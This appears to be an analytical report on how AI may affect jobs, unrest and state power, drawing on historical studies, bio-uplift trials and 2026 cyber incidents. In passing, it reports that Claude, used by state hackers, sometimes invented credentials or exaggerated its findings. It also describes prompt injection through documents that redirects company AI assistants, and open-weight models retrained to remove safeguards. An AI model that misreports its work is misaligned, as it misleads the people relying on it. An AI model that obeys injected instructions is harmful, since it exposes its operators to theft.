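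Canadian researchers have found less evidence of job losses from AI. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), a Statistics Canada study, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI. Mehdi and Frenette, who wrote the study, caution that the pandemic recovery, population change and trade tensions with the United States make recent trends hard to interpret. A newer Statistics Canada study also found little evidence that AI was behind the fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Canadian businesses have hired fewer people regardless of exposure to AI. Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* found that almost 90% of firms that adopted AI reported no change in staff numbers.

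Even so, unemployment among young Canadians reached 14.6% in September 2025, according to Statistics Canada, while the rate for all ages was 6.5% in June 2026. *The Weakest Link*, a study of Canada's youth labour market, attributes more than 89% of the recent rise to weak hiring rather than layoffs. A general slump could hide a small effect of AI. The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people's chances of getting work had fallen further in occupations highly exposed to AI than in others, but its comparison starts in 2019, before ChatGPT.

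Call centres are among the few industries where employment has fallen worldwide. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The fall began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of chatbots. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of the workers who left call centres found other jobs in customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay.

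This is reasonable evidence that some employers now need fewer beginners, though it doesn't amount to mass unemployment. Some forecasters expect far larger losses within a few years. Genre and Parpais surveyed about 7,000 French firms and found that they expect AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years.

A slowdown in hiring is also harder to organise against than a factory closure. When a factory closes, hundreds of people who know one another lose their wages on the same day, and they can name the company responsible. A graduate who sends out 200 applications can't tell which employer would have hired her before chatbots, and she may never meet the other applicants it rejected.

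### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Farm labourers in 1830s England had a much clearer target, the threshing machine. Threshing, or beating grain from its husks, provided up to half of their winter income. A horse-powered machine let one worker do the work of about five, and a water-powered machine the work of ten. Riots began in Kent in August 1830 and spread to 45 counties, with more than 3,000 cases of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on authorities. Rioters sent threatening letters signed with the name of an imaginary leader, Captain Swing.

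In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested whether threshing machines caused the unrest. They located the machines through agricultural surveys and newspaper advertisements, many for farms that came with a thresher, and compared riots across 9,674 parishes. The probability of a riot was 26.1% in parishes with a machine and 13.6% in those without.

This comparison could understate the effect of machines on riots if farmers avoided buying them where they expected trouble, or overstate it if something else about a parish encouraged both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore used differences in soil. Early machines could profitably thresh only wheat, and the amount of heavy clay affected how much wheat farmers grew. Parishes with only heavy soil had on average 0.034 fewer recorded machines and 0.218 fewer riots than similar parishes with none. If soil affected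 riots only through machines, each machine caused about 6.4 riots (0.218 ÷ 0.034).

That number is too large to take literally, since the average parish had 0.31 riots and a direct comparison gives fewer than 0.4 extra riots per machine. The records probably missed most machines. They list about 600 for all of England and Wales, yet rioters attacked 514 in the second half of 1830 alone. Each recorded machine may therefore represent several real ones. Soil could also have affected unrest in other ways, such as through the number of labourers that wheat farms employed. The evidence that machines contributed to the riots is good, but the size of their effect is uncertain.

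The job losses behind the riots were not enormous, but the labourers had little else to live on. In 1834 winter unemployment was about two percentage points higher in places that had adopted threshing machines than elsewhere. There were more riots per machine where landowners had enclosed common land that poor families had used for grazing animals or gathering fuel. There were fewer riots near manufacturing towns, where people could look for other work. A bad harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium added to the tension. In the American Economic Association's *Kill the machines* (2020), Voth compares the unrest to a wildfire.

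The army defeated the rioters, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, though the authorities carried out only a small share of them. Yet the riots seem to have changed the government's course. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, found that constituencies close to the riots were more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831. Parliament passed the Great Reform Act the next year, as Acemoglu and Robinson's theory of concessions under threat of revolt would predict. The Act mainly helped the middle class, and most farm labourers did not get the vote until 1884.

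An earlier version of *Rage Against the Machines* reports that the adoption of new technology and the number of patents grew more slowly for decades in areas affected by the riots. So the violence may have delayed automation locally, even though it failed to protect the people who took part.

### Industrial robots and the radical right

People in a democracy can vote against a government, which is much easier and safer than rioting. The best recent evidence of how automation affects voting comes from industrial robots. *Automation, workers' skills and job satisfaction* cites one study which estimated that each robot in the United States reduced employment by about three workers, and another which estimated that each robot in Germany eliminated about two manufacturing jobs. In Germany, new service jobs made up for the loss.

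Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They could not simply look at each person's current job. A man who lost factory work to a robot and now drives a van would seem unaffected. Instead, they estimated which jobs someone with his characteristics, such as age and education, would probably have held before robots spread. In simplified form:

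**exposure = pace of robot adoption × sum over occupations of (chance of holding the job × how easily robots can do it)**

Suppose there are only two occupations, factory work with an automation score of 0.8 and care work with a score of 0.1. Someone with a 40% chance of factory work scores 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.38. A graduate with a 5% chance scores 0.135. The same increase in robots therefore counts almost three times as much for the first person, whatever jobs they have now.

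Anelli and colleagues found that people more exposed to robots were more likely to support radical-right parties, even after allowing for hostility to immigration, cultural traditionalism and exposure to globalisation. Comparisons between whole regions hid much of the distress, because robots create both winners and losers in the same town. Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) found in *Political machinery* that Donald Trump gained more support in 2016 in parts of the United States with more robots. By their estimate, Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton if robot use had not grown in the years just before the election. But those states were so close that almost any factor could have tipped them, so the estimate doesn't show that robots had a large effect.

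The parties that gained campaigned mainly against immigration and established politicians, and few proposed to restrict robots. In *Misattributed blame?*, Wu (2022) found that Americans whose jobs were easier to automate were more likely to oppose free trade agreements and want less immigration, even after accounting for the usual explanations of those views. Farm labourers could see the threshing machine in the farmer's barn, but a worker whose factory shrinks over ten years may not know whether to blame a robot, a foreign supplier or his own manager. Job losses from AI could therefore strengthen politicians who don't intend to slow AI.

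These studies provide better evidence that automation causes anger than that anger causes political collapse. Radical-right parties have entered parliaments and governments across Europe, changing who holds power, but those institutions still function. The robot studies are also largely about factory workers, whereas language models affect office work, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that women's jobs are more exposed on average. Nobody knows whether displaced office workers would turn to the same parties.

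### The Depression in the United States and Germany

Unemployment reached about 25% in the United States in 1933. In Germany, about six million people were registered as unemployed in early 1932, around 30% of the workforce by common estimates. The Nazi Party's share of the vote rose from 2.6% in 1928 to 37% in July 1932, and President Hindenburg appointed Adolf Hitler chancellor the following January. American voters removed their government in 1932, but they elected Franklin Roosevelt, with 57% of the vote. The Socialist and Communist candidates together received under 3%.

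In the summer of 1932, thousands of unemployed American veterans, known as the Bonus Army, camped in Washington to demand early payment of a promised bonus. President Herbert Hoover sent troops, who drove them out and burned their camps. But the protesters and other Americans could still vote against Hoover in an ordinary election that November, and his successor changed policy within weeks of taking office, introducing federal relief and then public jobs.

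King, Rosen and colleagues (2008), in *Ordinary Economic Voting Behavior in the Extraordinary Election of Adolf Hitler*, found that unemployed Germans tended to turn to the Communists. The Nazis gained most among people the slump had hurt but who were unlikely to lose a job, such as shopkeepers and other self-employed people. The number of job losses may therefore be a poor guide to the political effect, since people who fear losing their standing also react.

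Chancellor Heinrich Brüning made the damage worse by responding to the slump with spending cuts, tax rises and lower unemployment benefits. *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party* (Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues, 2021) compared about a thousand districts over four elections from 1930 to 1933 and found that those hit harder by these measures voted more heavily for the Nazis. Who people blamed for the slump also mattered. *Financial Crises and Political Radicalization* (Doerr, Gissler and colleagues, 2022) found that the Nazi vote rose more in towns exposed to the 1931 failure of Danatbank, especially where antisemitism had a long history. Danatbank was a large bank whose Jewish manager featured in Nazi propaganda.

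Comparing Germany with the United States shows little because the two countries differed in so many ways. Germany had lost a war, its democracy was only fourteen years old, and proportional representation gave small parties seats in parliament. De Bromhead, Eichengreen and O'Rourke (2013), in *Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s*, therefore examined 171 elections in 28 countries. Hard times raised the vote for far-right parties that rejected democracy, but mainly where democracy was new, such parties already existed and the electoral system made it easy for them to win seats. The effect was strongest where governments let the slump drag on.

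More recent cases fit this account. In 2013, unemployment passed 25% in both Spain and Greece, close to the rate in the United States in 1933. Huge crowds protested, new parties grew and governments lost office, but both democracies survived. Both countries had pensions and public health care, though cuts had weakened them, and many unemployed people lived on a parent's or grandparent's income. Both countries also belonged to the European Union, which lent them money on harsh terms.

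The type of crisis may matter too. In *Going to Extremes*, Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2016) examined more than 800 elections in 20 rich countries over 140 years. After a financial crisis, far-right parties increased their vote share by about 30% on average, for example from 10% to 13%. Funke and colleagues found no similar pattern after ordinary recessions or other severe economic shocks, possibly because people see a financial crisis as somebody's fault. Many would probably see mass layoffs by very profitable AI companies the same way.

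### How people are reacting to AI

Worry about AI and jobs is widespread. In a 2025 French survey reported by DG Trésor, 62% of respondents thought AI put jobs at risk. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in August 2025 found that 71% of Americans feared AI would put too many people out of work permanently. But people can worry about AI without changing how they vote, let alone joining a protest, so these figures show how many people a movement might appeal to if job losses became common.

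The most successful protests so far have been against data centres. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks the disputes, estimated that local opposition blocked or delayed $98 billion of US projects between late March and June 2025. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against a large data centre known as Project Blue after residents packed public meetings, though its developer kept pursuing it outside the city. Unlike unemployed graduates, these campaigners have a visible target and a council that can refuse a permit. They have objected mainly to noise and to the water and electricity that data centres use, so their campaigns could slow AI without having much to do with jobs.

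Strikers have won limits on AI in a few industries. Hollywood writers struck for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract that bars studios from requiring them to use AI or counting its output as a writer's work. In October 2024 about 45,000 dockworkers closed ports on the US East and Gulf coasts for three days, and their union later won restrictions on automated equipment. Both groups struck while employers still needed them, but many other workers may not feel threatened enough to strike while they still have that leverage.

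Politicians have also begun to respond. In September 2026 US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to a critical article in the magazine *Reason*, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law, and Casar has since named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a more modest bill that would require large companies to report layoffs caused by AI. Their joint sponsorship suggests that the issue doesn't yet divide neatly along party lines.

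A speaker told a committee of France's Assemblée nationale that a possible AI shock to the labour market was a major political risk. The speaker added that firms start by limiting hiring while a technology is immature, so young people feel the effect first.

Parliament passed the Reform Act two years after the Swing riots began, whereas US lawmakers are already debating AI while unemployment is at 4%. A government could therefore change course before most of the expected job losses occur. But introducing a bill is easy, and neither of these two bills has passed.

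### When unemployment leads to resignation

Unemployed people often withdraw from public life. In 1931 and 1932 researchers studied Marienthal, an Austrian village where almost everyone had depended on a textile mill that had closed. Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel (1933) found in *Marienthal* that most families had become resigned, with few plans and little hope, and kept their households going as best they could. Library loans roughly halved between 1929 and 1931, although borrowing had become free and people had far more time to read. Political activity shrank too.

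Marienthal was one village, and its workers knew that no other employer nearby was hiring. The rioters of 1830 were also desperate, but they could hope to get their winter work back by breaking the machines that had replaced them. People seem more likely to act when they think they could regain what they have lost. If AI makes the old jobs seem unlikely to return, people are more likely to resign themselves to the loss unless someone proposes a different demand, such as a share of AI profits.

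A state can be unstable even when its public is resigned. Austria's chancellor, Engelbert Dollfuss, shut down parliament in March 1933 and ruled by decree. When socialists fought back the following year, the army defeated them in a few days and most workers did not join a general strike. Unemployment had weakened the people most likely to defend democracy, which helped Dollfuss entrench himself.

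### Displaced professionals

AI may first displace people who are good at organising. Lawyers, programmers and journalists know how to write a petition, raise money and deal with officials, and many have savings to live on while they campaign. In *"The People Want the Fall of the Regime"*, Campante and Chor (2014) used World Values Survey data from dozens of countries and found that educated people were more likely to protest if they earned less than their backgrounds would predict. Leaders were also more likely to lose office in countries where education was rising and the economy was weak. These are correlations, and people inclined to protest may also choose lower-paid work, but the first finding fits a graduate who can't get the job she trained for.

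After President Pervez Musharraf suspended Pakistan's chief justice in 2007, the country's lawyers boycotted courts and marched in the streets for two years. Musharraf resigned in 2008, partly under pressure from their movement, and the judge returned to office in 2009. The lawyers were defending the courts and still had jobs, so their networks were intact and they could disrupt trials by refusing to work. Lawyers replaced by AI would keep their contacts for a while but could no longer disrupt trials this way.

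Professionals also have alternatives to protest. Doctors and lawyers already work under licensing rules, and they can lobby for laws that require a human to sign a diagnosis or appear in court. If they succeed, they prevent the widespread job losses that could lead to unrest. Programmers and customer service staff have no such rules. Better-paid workers can also often move into another job, even if it pays less. The claim that professionals would organise better is plausible but mostly untested, because technology has never displaced a large professional class within a few years.

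### Income support

Governments can also make people who lose their jobs less likely to become desperate. *Austerity and Anarchy* (Ponticelli and Voth, 2020) found that budget cuts in European countries between 1919 and 2008 tended to accompany more riots, demonstrations, strikes and assassinations, and that recessions alone did not explain this. Unrest was less likely to follow cuts in countries with stronger constraints on their leaders. *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?* (Fetzer, 2019) found that people and places in the United Kingdom that were more exposed to welfare cuts after 2010 moved further towards the UK Independence Party. It estimated that, without those cuts, Remain could have won the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union.

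Both studies are about taking support away. People may resent losing a benefit more than they appreciate a new one, so these results don't prove that a new payment would calm people who have lost careers. The Covid pandemic provides some evidence on new payments. US unemployment jumped to almost 15% in April 2020, but Congress sent money to most households and added $600 a week to unemployment benefits. By the broadest official measure, which counts such aid, poverty fell from about 12% in 2019 to 9% in 2020. There was little organised protest over lost jobs. But people expected their jobs to come back and could attribute losing them to lockdowns, so the episode is only partly comparable to losing a career.

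Supporting people who lose their jobs to AI would be expensive but not impossible for a rich country. If 10% of the US labour force, or 17 million people, each received $30,000 a year, the cost would be about $510 billion, or 1.7% of a $30 trillion economy. At 40% of the labour force, it would be about $2 trillion, or 6.8%. If AI made the economy grow, the share would be smaller. It may be harder to pass the necessary taxes if the companies and shareholders who gained from AI oppose them.

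Money also doesn't replace everything that people get from a job. The researchers in Marienthal saw men with unlimited free time lose track of the day, and their wives often complained that they were late for lunch. Most families received a very small benefit for a time. In an LSE blog post on their findings, Caprettini and Voth recommend welfare support and other employment rather than slowing new technology. Their data support the employment recommendation more directly, since there were fewer riots where other jobs were within reach. England already had a welfare system in 1830, the Poor Laws, which paid many underemployed labourers but did not prevent the riots.

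The evidence is therefore much stronger for using income support to avoid extra anger during a slump than for using it as a permanent substitute for work. The effect of income support would also depend on whether people believed it would last, as with the concessions in Acemoglu and Robinson's model.

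## Capabilities that spread to small groups and ordinary citizens

Strikes, riots and elections give people power only when many take part. AI could change that by letting a few people do damage that used to take an army or a state laboratory, which would make any society harder to govern and, at worst, leave it without a functioning state. AI could also give ordinary citizens help with law, accounts and organising that only the rich and powerful could once afford. This might make governments easier to hold to account, though it could also help people do without them.

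### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The best-known argument about technology that makes destruction easy is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided one through luck.

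Bostrom imagines a history in which nuclear weapons turned out to be easy to make. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In his scenario, a student could cause a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. A government could ban the research and confiscate glass, but physicists elsewhere would make the same discovery and some glass would remain. In his optimistic version, people abandon the cities and live under constant surveillance, while in the pessimistic one law and order break down entirely.

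His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- States have no reliable way to solve global problems together when their vital security is at stake.
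- People and states have varied motives, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (the Second World War killed about 3%), or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

The danger from small groups depends on how many people can cause a disaster and what share of them would want to. Suppose one person in a million would want to. If only 10,000 specialists have the skill, the expected number of attackers is 0.01. If AI gives the same skill to 100 million people, the expected number rises to 100, even if nobody's motives change. This assumes skill and motive are unrelated, which may be too pessimistic. It also assumes everyone who tries will succeed. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with money and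 trained scientists, failed in its attempts to use anthrax and botulinum toxin before its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people in 1995.

Bostrom doubts that persuasion or better mental health care could remove the danger of a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody knows whether the destruction would take one attacker or thousands, so he guesses that halving the number of people willing to cause it might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%. He argues that general protection against such technologies would require the police to intercept anyone who started preparing an attack. He describes a system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and software alerts an officer to suspicious behaviour. He calculates that it would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. He says little about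 how governments might abuse such a system, but warns readers not to infer that the objections are weak.

Bostrom treats the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson replies in a blog post, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, that he has yet to see data showing small groups becoming steadily more destructive, whether with guns, germs or hacking. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, points out that deaths in conflict show no clear long-run trend despite enormous changes in weapons. Cullen O'Keefe objects in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* that deaths in conflict don't measure how easy it is to attack. For example, deaths might stay the same if attacks became easier but states also had stronger reasons to avoid war. The historical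 record is a good reason to doubt that every new weapon favours attackers, but it can't rule out an unprecedented weapon that does.

### When more effort helps the defender

The offence–defence balance is the cost of attacking compared with the cost of defending. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, argue that it can change direction as both sides invest more. In their example, a wall along half of a country's border does little good because an invader can go round it, but doubling its length closes the gap and makes it far more than twice as useful.

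They apply the same reasoning to software. Suppose a program has N flaws. An attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. The chance that the defender has missed any particular flaw is (N − D)/N. As long as neither side has found everything, the attacker can therefore expect to have:

**usable flaws = A × (N − D)/N**

The table applies this to a program with ten flaws when both sides make the same effort.

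| Flaws each side finds | Chance that the defender missed a given flaw | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 70% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 9 | 10% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 |

Better tools for finding software flaws help attackers until each side finds half of the flaws, and after that they help defenders. So a wave of AI-assisted attacks could be an early stage on the way to much safer software, and doesn't prove that AI will favour attackers permanently.

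The model also leaves out the new flaws that programmers keep adding as AI helps them write far more code. It doesn't account for the possibility that the two sides may make unequal efforts either. If an attacker finds five flaws and a small software company finds one, the attacker can use 4.5 on average. But Garfinkel and Dafoe note that automated tools might lead both sides to the same flaws, which would favour the defender.

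Their argument works only if a defender who fully covers a point can hold it. They think this may be true of drone swarms but probably not of missile defence, and they leave pathogen attacks to later work. Biological attacks look harder to defend against than software attacks in one respect. A company can send a software fix to a billion devices within days, while a vaccine takes months to develop and make, and people have to agree to take it.

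### Cyberattacks in 2026

Even in software, finding a flaw doesn't fix it. In October 2026 researchers using AI found serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. *“Black October” Shows How AI Is Changing the Economics of Hacking* (Global Rift, 2026) reports that attackers moved to exploit them within hours. Lake (2026) reports in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’* that a PHP flaw involved in that month's attacks was about ten years old. Every website owner still had to install the fix, while attackers could start as soon as they knew where to look. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model leaves out this delay, because it treats defenders as safe from a flaw once they have found it.

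The website *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists published reports of attacks in which AI use is stated or credibly suspected, with 27 in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. AI carried out part of the attack itself in 13 of the 2025 cases and 79 of the 2026 cases, and only assisted a person in the rest. The site grades about half of its 289 entries since 2023 as confirmed, and only 57 were reported by two or more independent publishers. Some of the increase may reflect greater interest from journalists and security firms, but that would not as easily explain why AI carried out part of the attack in a larger share of cases.

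State hackers have used AI too. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to target about 30 organisations, with AI doing 80–90% of the work. Only a few of the attacks succeeded, and Claude sometimes invented credentials or exaggerated what it had found.

Defenders have made progress as well. In August 2025 the US military research agency DARPA held the final of a contest for AI systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. The teams' systems found 54 flaws planted by the organisers and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws. At that price, many organisations could afford to check software that nobody has reviewed for years.

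Criminals could disrupt a government even before they had useful AI. In 2022 the ransomware gang Conti crippled Costa Rica's tax and customs systems, and the new president declared a national emergency. Traders had to use paper forms for weeks. Global Rift reports that the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, confirmed in December 2026 that unauthorised activity on federal networks, apparently involving AI tools, had led to "some data compromise". These attacks embarrassed governments and interrupted their work without threatening their hold on power. An absent Leviathan would require much more, such as repeated attacks that left a state unable to collect taxes or pay its police.

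### The Binance theft

The largest theft of 2026 is weaker evidence for the power of small groups than it first appears. On 29 October hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) traces the operation back five months, to when an engineer downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. In September they posed as an employer and persuaded a second engineer to run a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October they used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two more developers' systems. Nine days later they emptied five wallets of one currency within four minutes, then moved on to others.

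People disagree about how much AI helped the Binance hackers. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said that AI is making hacking "so much easier" (24/7 Wall St., *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack*, 2026), though he has an interest in making the theft look hard to prevent. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, found no evidence that AI agents carried out the attack, but thought its speed suggested that the hackers had used AI to improve their methods. Ori Segal, who runs a security company, said of the fake recruiter, the malicious file and the reused passwords that "none of it required a model" (The Jerusalem Post, *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*). He thought the only new thing was that the attackers had used the victim's AI.

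Segal has the better case on the published evidence. Speed is weak evidence of AI use, because ordinary scripts can also move money through thousands of accounts. But his own observation points to a new weakness. Lee (2026), in the Korean legal column *AI & Law*, describes how an attacker can hide an instruction in a document so that a company's AI assistant follows it. An assistant that can only summarise files might make an embarrassing mistake, while one that can also send emails and payments could do serious damage. Companies that adopt AI agents quickly may therefore become easier to attack even if attackers' methods stay the same.

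The FBI blamed North Korea for the theft of cryptocurrency from Binance, but North Korea denied it. According to Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*, US agencies see stolen cryptocurrency as a major source of money for the country's weapons programmes. If the FBI is right, a patient state with experienced hackers carried out the theft, and the money helped to entrench one of the world's most repressive governments. Cyberattacks can strengthen incumbents elsewhere even as they make their victims harder to govern.

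### A biology laboratory with and without AI

Biological weapons are a more direct test of Bostrom's hypothesis because a pathogen released once could spread around the world. AI models score well on written virology tests, but someone making a virus also has to keep cells alive and handle tiny amounts of liquid without contaminating them.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public experiment on whether AI helps with this practical work. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory without an instructor. Together, the tasks modelled how to build a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless type common in gene therapy. All participants could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading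 AI models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

AI made no significant difference to whether people finished the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI finished them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 27% and 12%. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a technique is easier to copy after watching someone do it. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and novices couldn't spot the errors.

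But there were signs of a smaller benefit. People with AI were more likely to succeed at growing cells (69% against 55%), and did so about six days sooner. They also got further through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

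So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn beginners into virologists, but weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, or about trained biologists, who can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question. The participants also didn't have to find money, buy materials or avoid the police, all of which would make a real attack harder.

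### What the printing press did to rulers

Forecasts that AI will help citizens organise against their rulers often start with the printing press. Hammond, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that cheap print let English dissenters find one another and coordinate against the Church, and that this led to civil war and the execution of the king. He dates the collapse of press controls to 1643.

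Historians would say that royal authority in England broke down before most of the surge in print, though pamphlets then helped to deepen the conflict. Charles I recalled Parliament in 1640 because he needed money to fight a rebellion in Scotland. In July 1641 Parliament abolished the Star Chamber, the court that had enforced censorship, and the number of titles printed each year rose from under 1,000 in 1640 to about 4,000 in 1642. Parliament brought licensing back in June 1643. England had also had printing presses since the 1470s, so the technology alone can't explain why war came in 1642.

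The evidence from the Reformation is stronger. Jared Rubin found in *Printing and Protestants* (2014) that cities with a press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. Printers might have settled in places already open to new ideas, so he also used each city's distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg worked and from which printing spread, to predict which cities had a press, and the result held. Yet many German princes adopted the new faith and took over church land, so the press helped reshape power but did not leave it with ordinary people.

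Ordinary people who used print to organise could still lose. In 1525 rebellious German peasants published their demands as the *Twelve Articles*, which went through about 25 editions in two months. The princes' armies crushed the revolt and killed up to 100,000 people. Rulers and churches used presses too. Gutenberg printed indulgences, the certificates whose sale later provoked Luther's protest.

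Historians also disagree about how much the printing press itself mattered. Elizabeth Eisenstein argued in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979) that print transformed religion and science by producing many identical copies of a text. Adrian Johns replied in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that early printed books were full of errors and piracy, and that people learned to trust them only after printers, scholars and officials developed ways to check them. If Johns is right, the political effect of AI will depend heavily on who checks its answers and whether the public trusts them. The history of printing supports the claim that cheap communication helps dissenters, but dissenters did best where authority had already split or some of the powerful took their side.

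### Cheaper expertise and bargaining

Unlike a printing press, AI can answer a person's own question. Page (2026) argues in *AI and democracy* that this could shift power from experts to laypeople and from politicians to voters. A citizen could ask an AI model whether a minister's claim fits the evidence and what the minister said about the same issue five years ago. If enough people did this, politicians would have more reason to avoid doubtful claims.

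Page cites an experiment with about 3,000 participants in which people who used AI to investigate political questions became more accurate. Ordinary internet searches produced about the same gains, so AI's advantage may be that it takes less effort. He also describes a Brazilian project, begun in 2016, in which activists built a program called Rosie to search politicians' expenses for suspicious claims and publish them. Software can check thousands of restaurant receipts that no citizen would read. An alert still achieves nothing unless an auditor, a journalist or a voter acts on it. Tax officials had the same problem with the AI model that found fraudulent companies.

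Cheap expertise can also be bad. The US company DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", but the Federal Trade Commission found it had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000. AI models have improved greatly since then, but people who can't afford a lawyer are the least able to notice when an AI lawyer is wrong.

Séb Krier, who wrote *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* with Bullock and Hammond, goes further in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), which suggests that personal AI agents could negotiate for people over problems that now need a regulator or go unsolved. The idea comes from the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that people can settle disputes over harms such as noise by bargaining, if bargaining is cheap enough.

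Suppose a nightclub earns an extra £1,500 by staying open late, and 200 neighbours would each pay £10 for a quiet night. Together they value quiet at £2,000, so they could pay the club £1,700 to close early and everyone would gain. But if negotiating costs each neighbour £5 in time and trouble, the total of £1,000 exceeds the £500 gain from a deal, so the club stays open. If AI agents cut the cost to 10p each, bargaining costs £20 and a deal becomes worthwhile.

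Making negotiation easier doesn't solve everything. A neighbour who wants a quiet night could tell her agent to say that she doesn't mind the noise, and let the others pay for the quiet. The outcome also depends on who already has rights. If the law gives the neighbours a right to quiet, the club must pay them; otherwise they must pay the club, which poor neighbours may be unable to afford. Krier accepts that the state would still have to set the basic rules and enforce agreements. His proposal would therefore let citizens bypass some regulators, but they would need courts as much as they do now.

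Page's optimism depends on AI models that serve their users, and on enough competition to stop a few companies from biasing the models' answers. He also warns that the same fall in costs would make surveillance cheaper, and a citizen's AI agent would protect her less if the state could read everything she told it.

### Nepal's online assembly

In September 2025, Nepal's government blocked 26 social media platforms that had not registered with it. Young people already angry about corruption protested, and on 8 September police killed at least 19 of them. The prime minister resigned the next day as crowds set fire to parliament.

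With no government in place, tens of thousands of people gathered on Discord, a chat service popular with video gamers, to debate who should lead an interim government. The server belonged to a youth group called Hami Nepal and had more than 100,000 members. Participants held several polls, and Sushila Karki, a former chief justice, reportedly won about half of some 7,700 votes in the last. The head of the army had meanwhile begun talks with protesters' representatives, and on 12 September the president swore Karki in. She called an election for March 2026.

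The assembly gave a leaderless movement a candidate within three days, which would have been very difficult without the internet. But only about 7,700 people voted, in a country of 30 million, and nobody could be sure that they were all Nepali. Their choice counted only because the army and the president accepted it. The protesters destabilised the state for a few days, and then the old institutions helped transfer power in an orderly way.

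None of this required AI, but AI might help such a large crowd agree. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler and colleagues (2024) tested a model that drafts statements for groups to endorse. Participants preferred its drafts to those of human mediators 56% of the time. However, the groups were small and did not have to persuade an army.

Movements that grow quickly online can also be weak. Zeynep Tufekci argues in *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017) that older movements built trust and learned to make decisions during the long, dull work of organising, such as arranging lifts during a bus boycott. Digital tools let people skip that work, and their movements often struggle when the government pushes back. AI that drafts the leaflets and plans the march might make this problem worse.

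### Open or restricted access

Citizens can't rely on AI to check the powerful if a few companies or a government can cut off their access. Open-weight models reduce that danger because anyone can keep a copy. But a user can also retrain a copy to remove its safeguards. The developer can't watch for misuse of that copy or close the user's account, both of which Anthropic could do when it discovered the Chinese hacking campaign.

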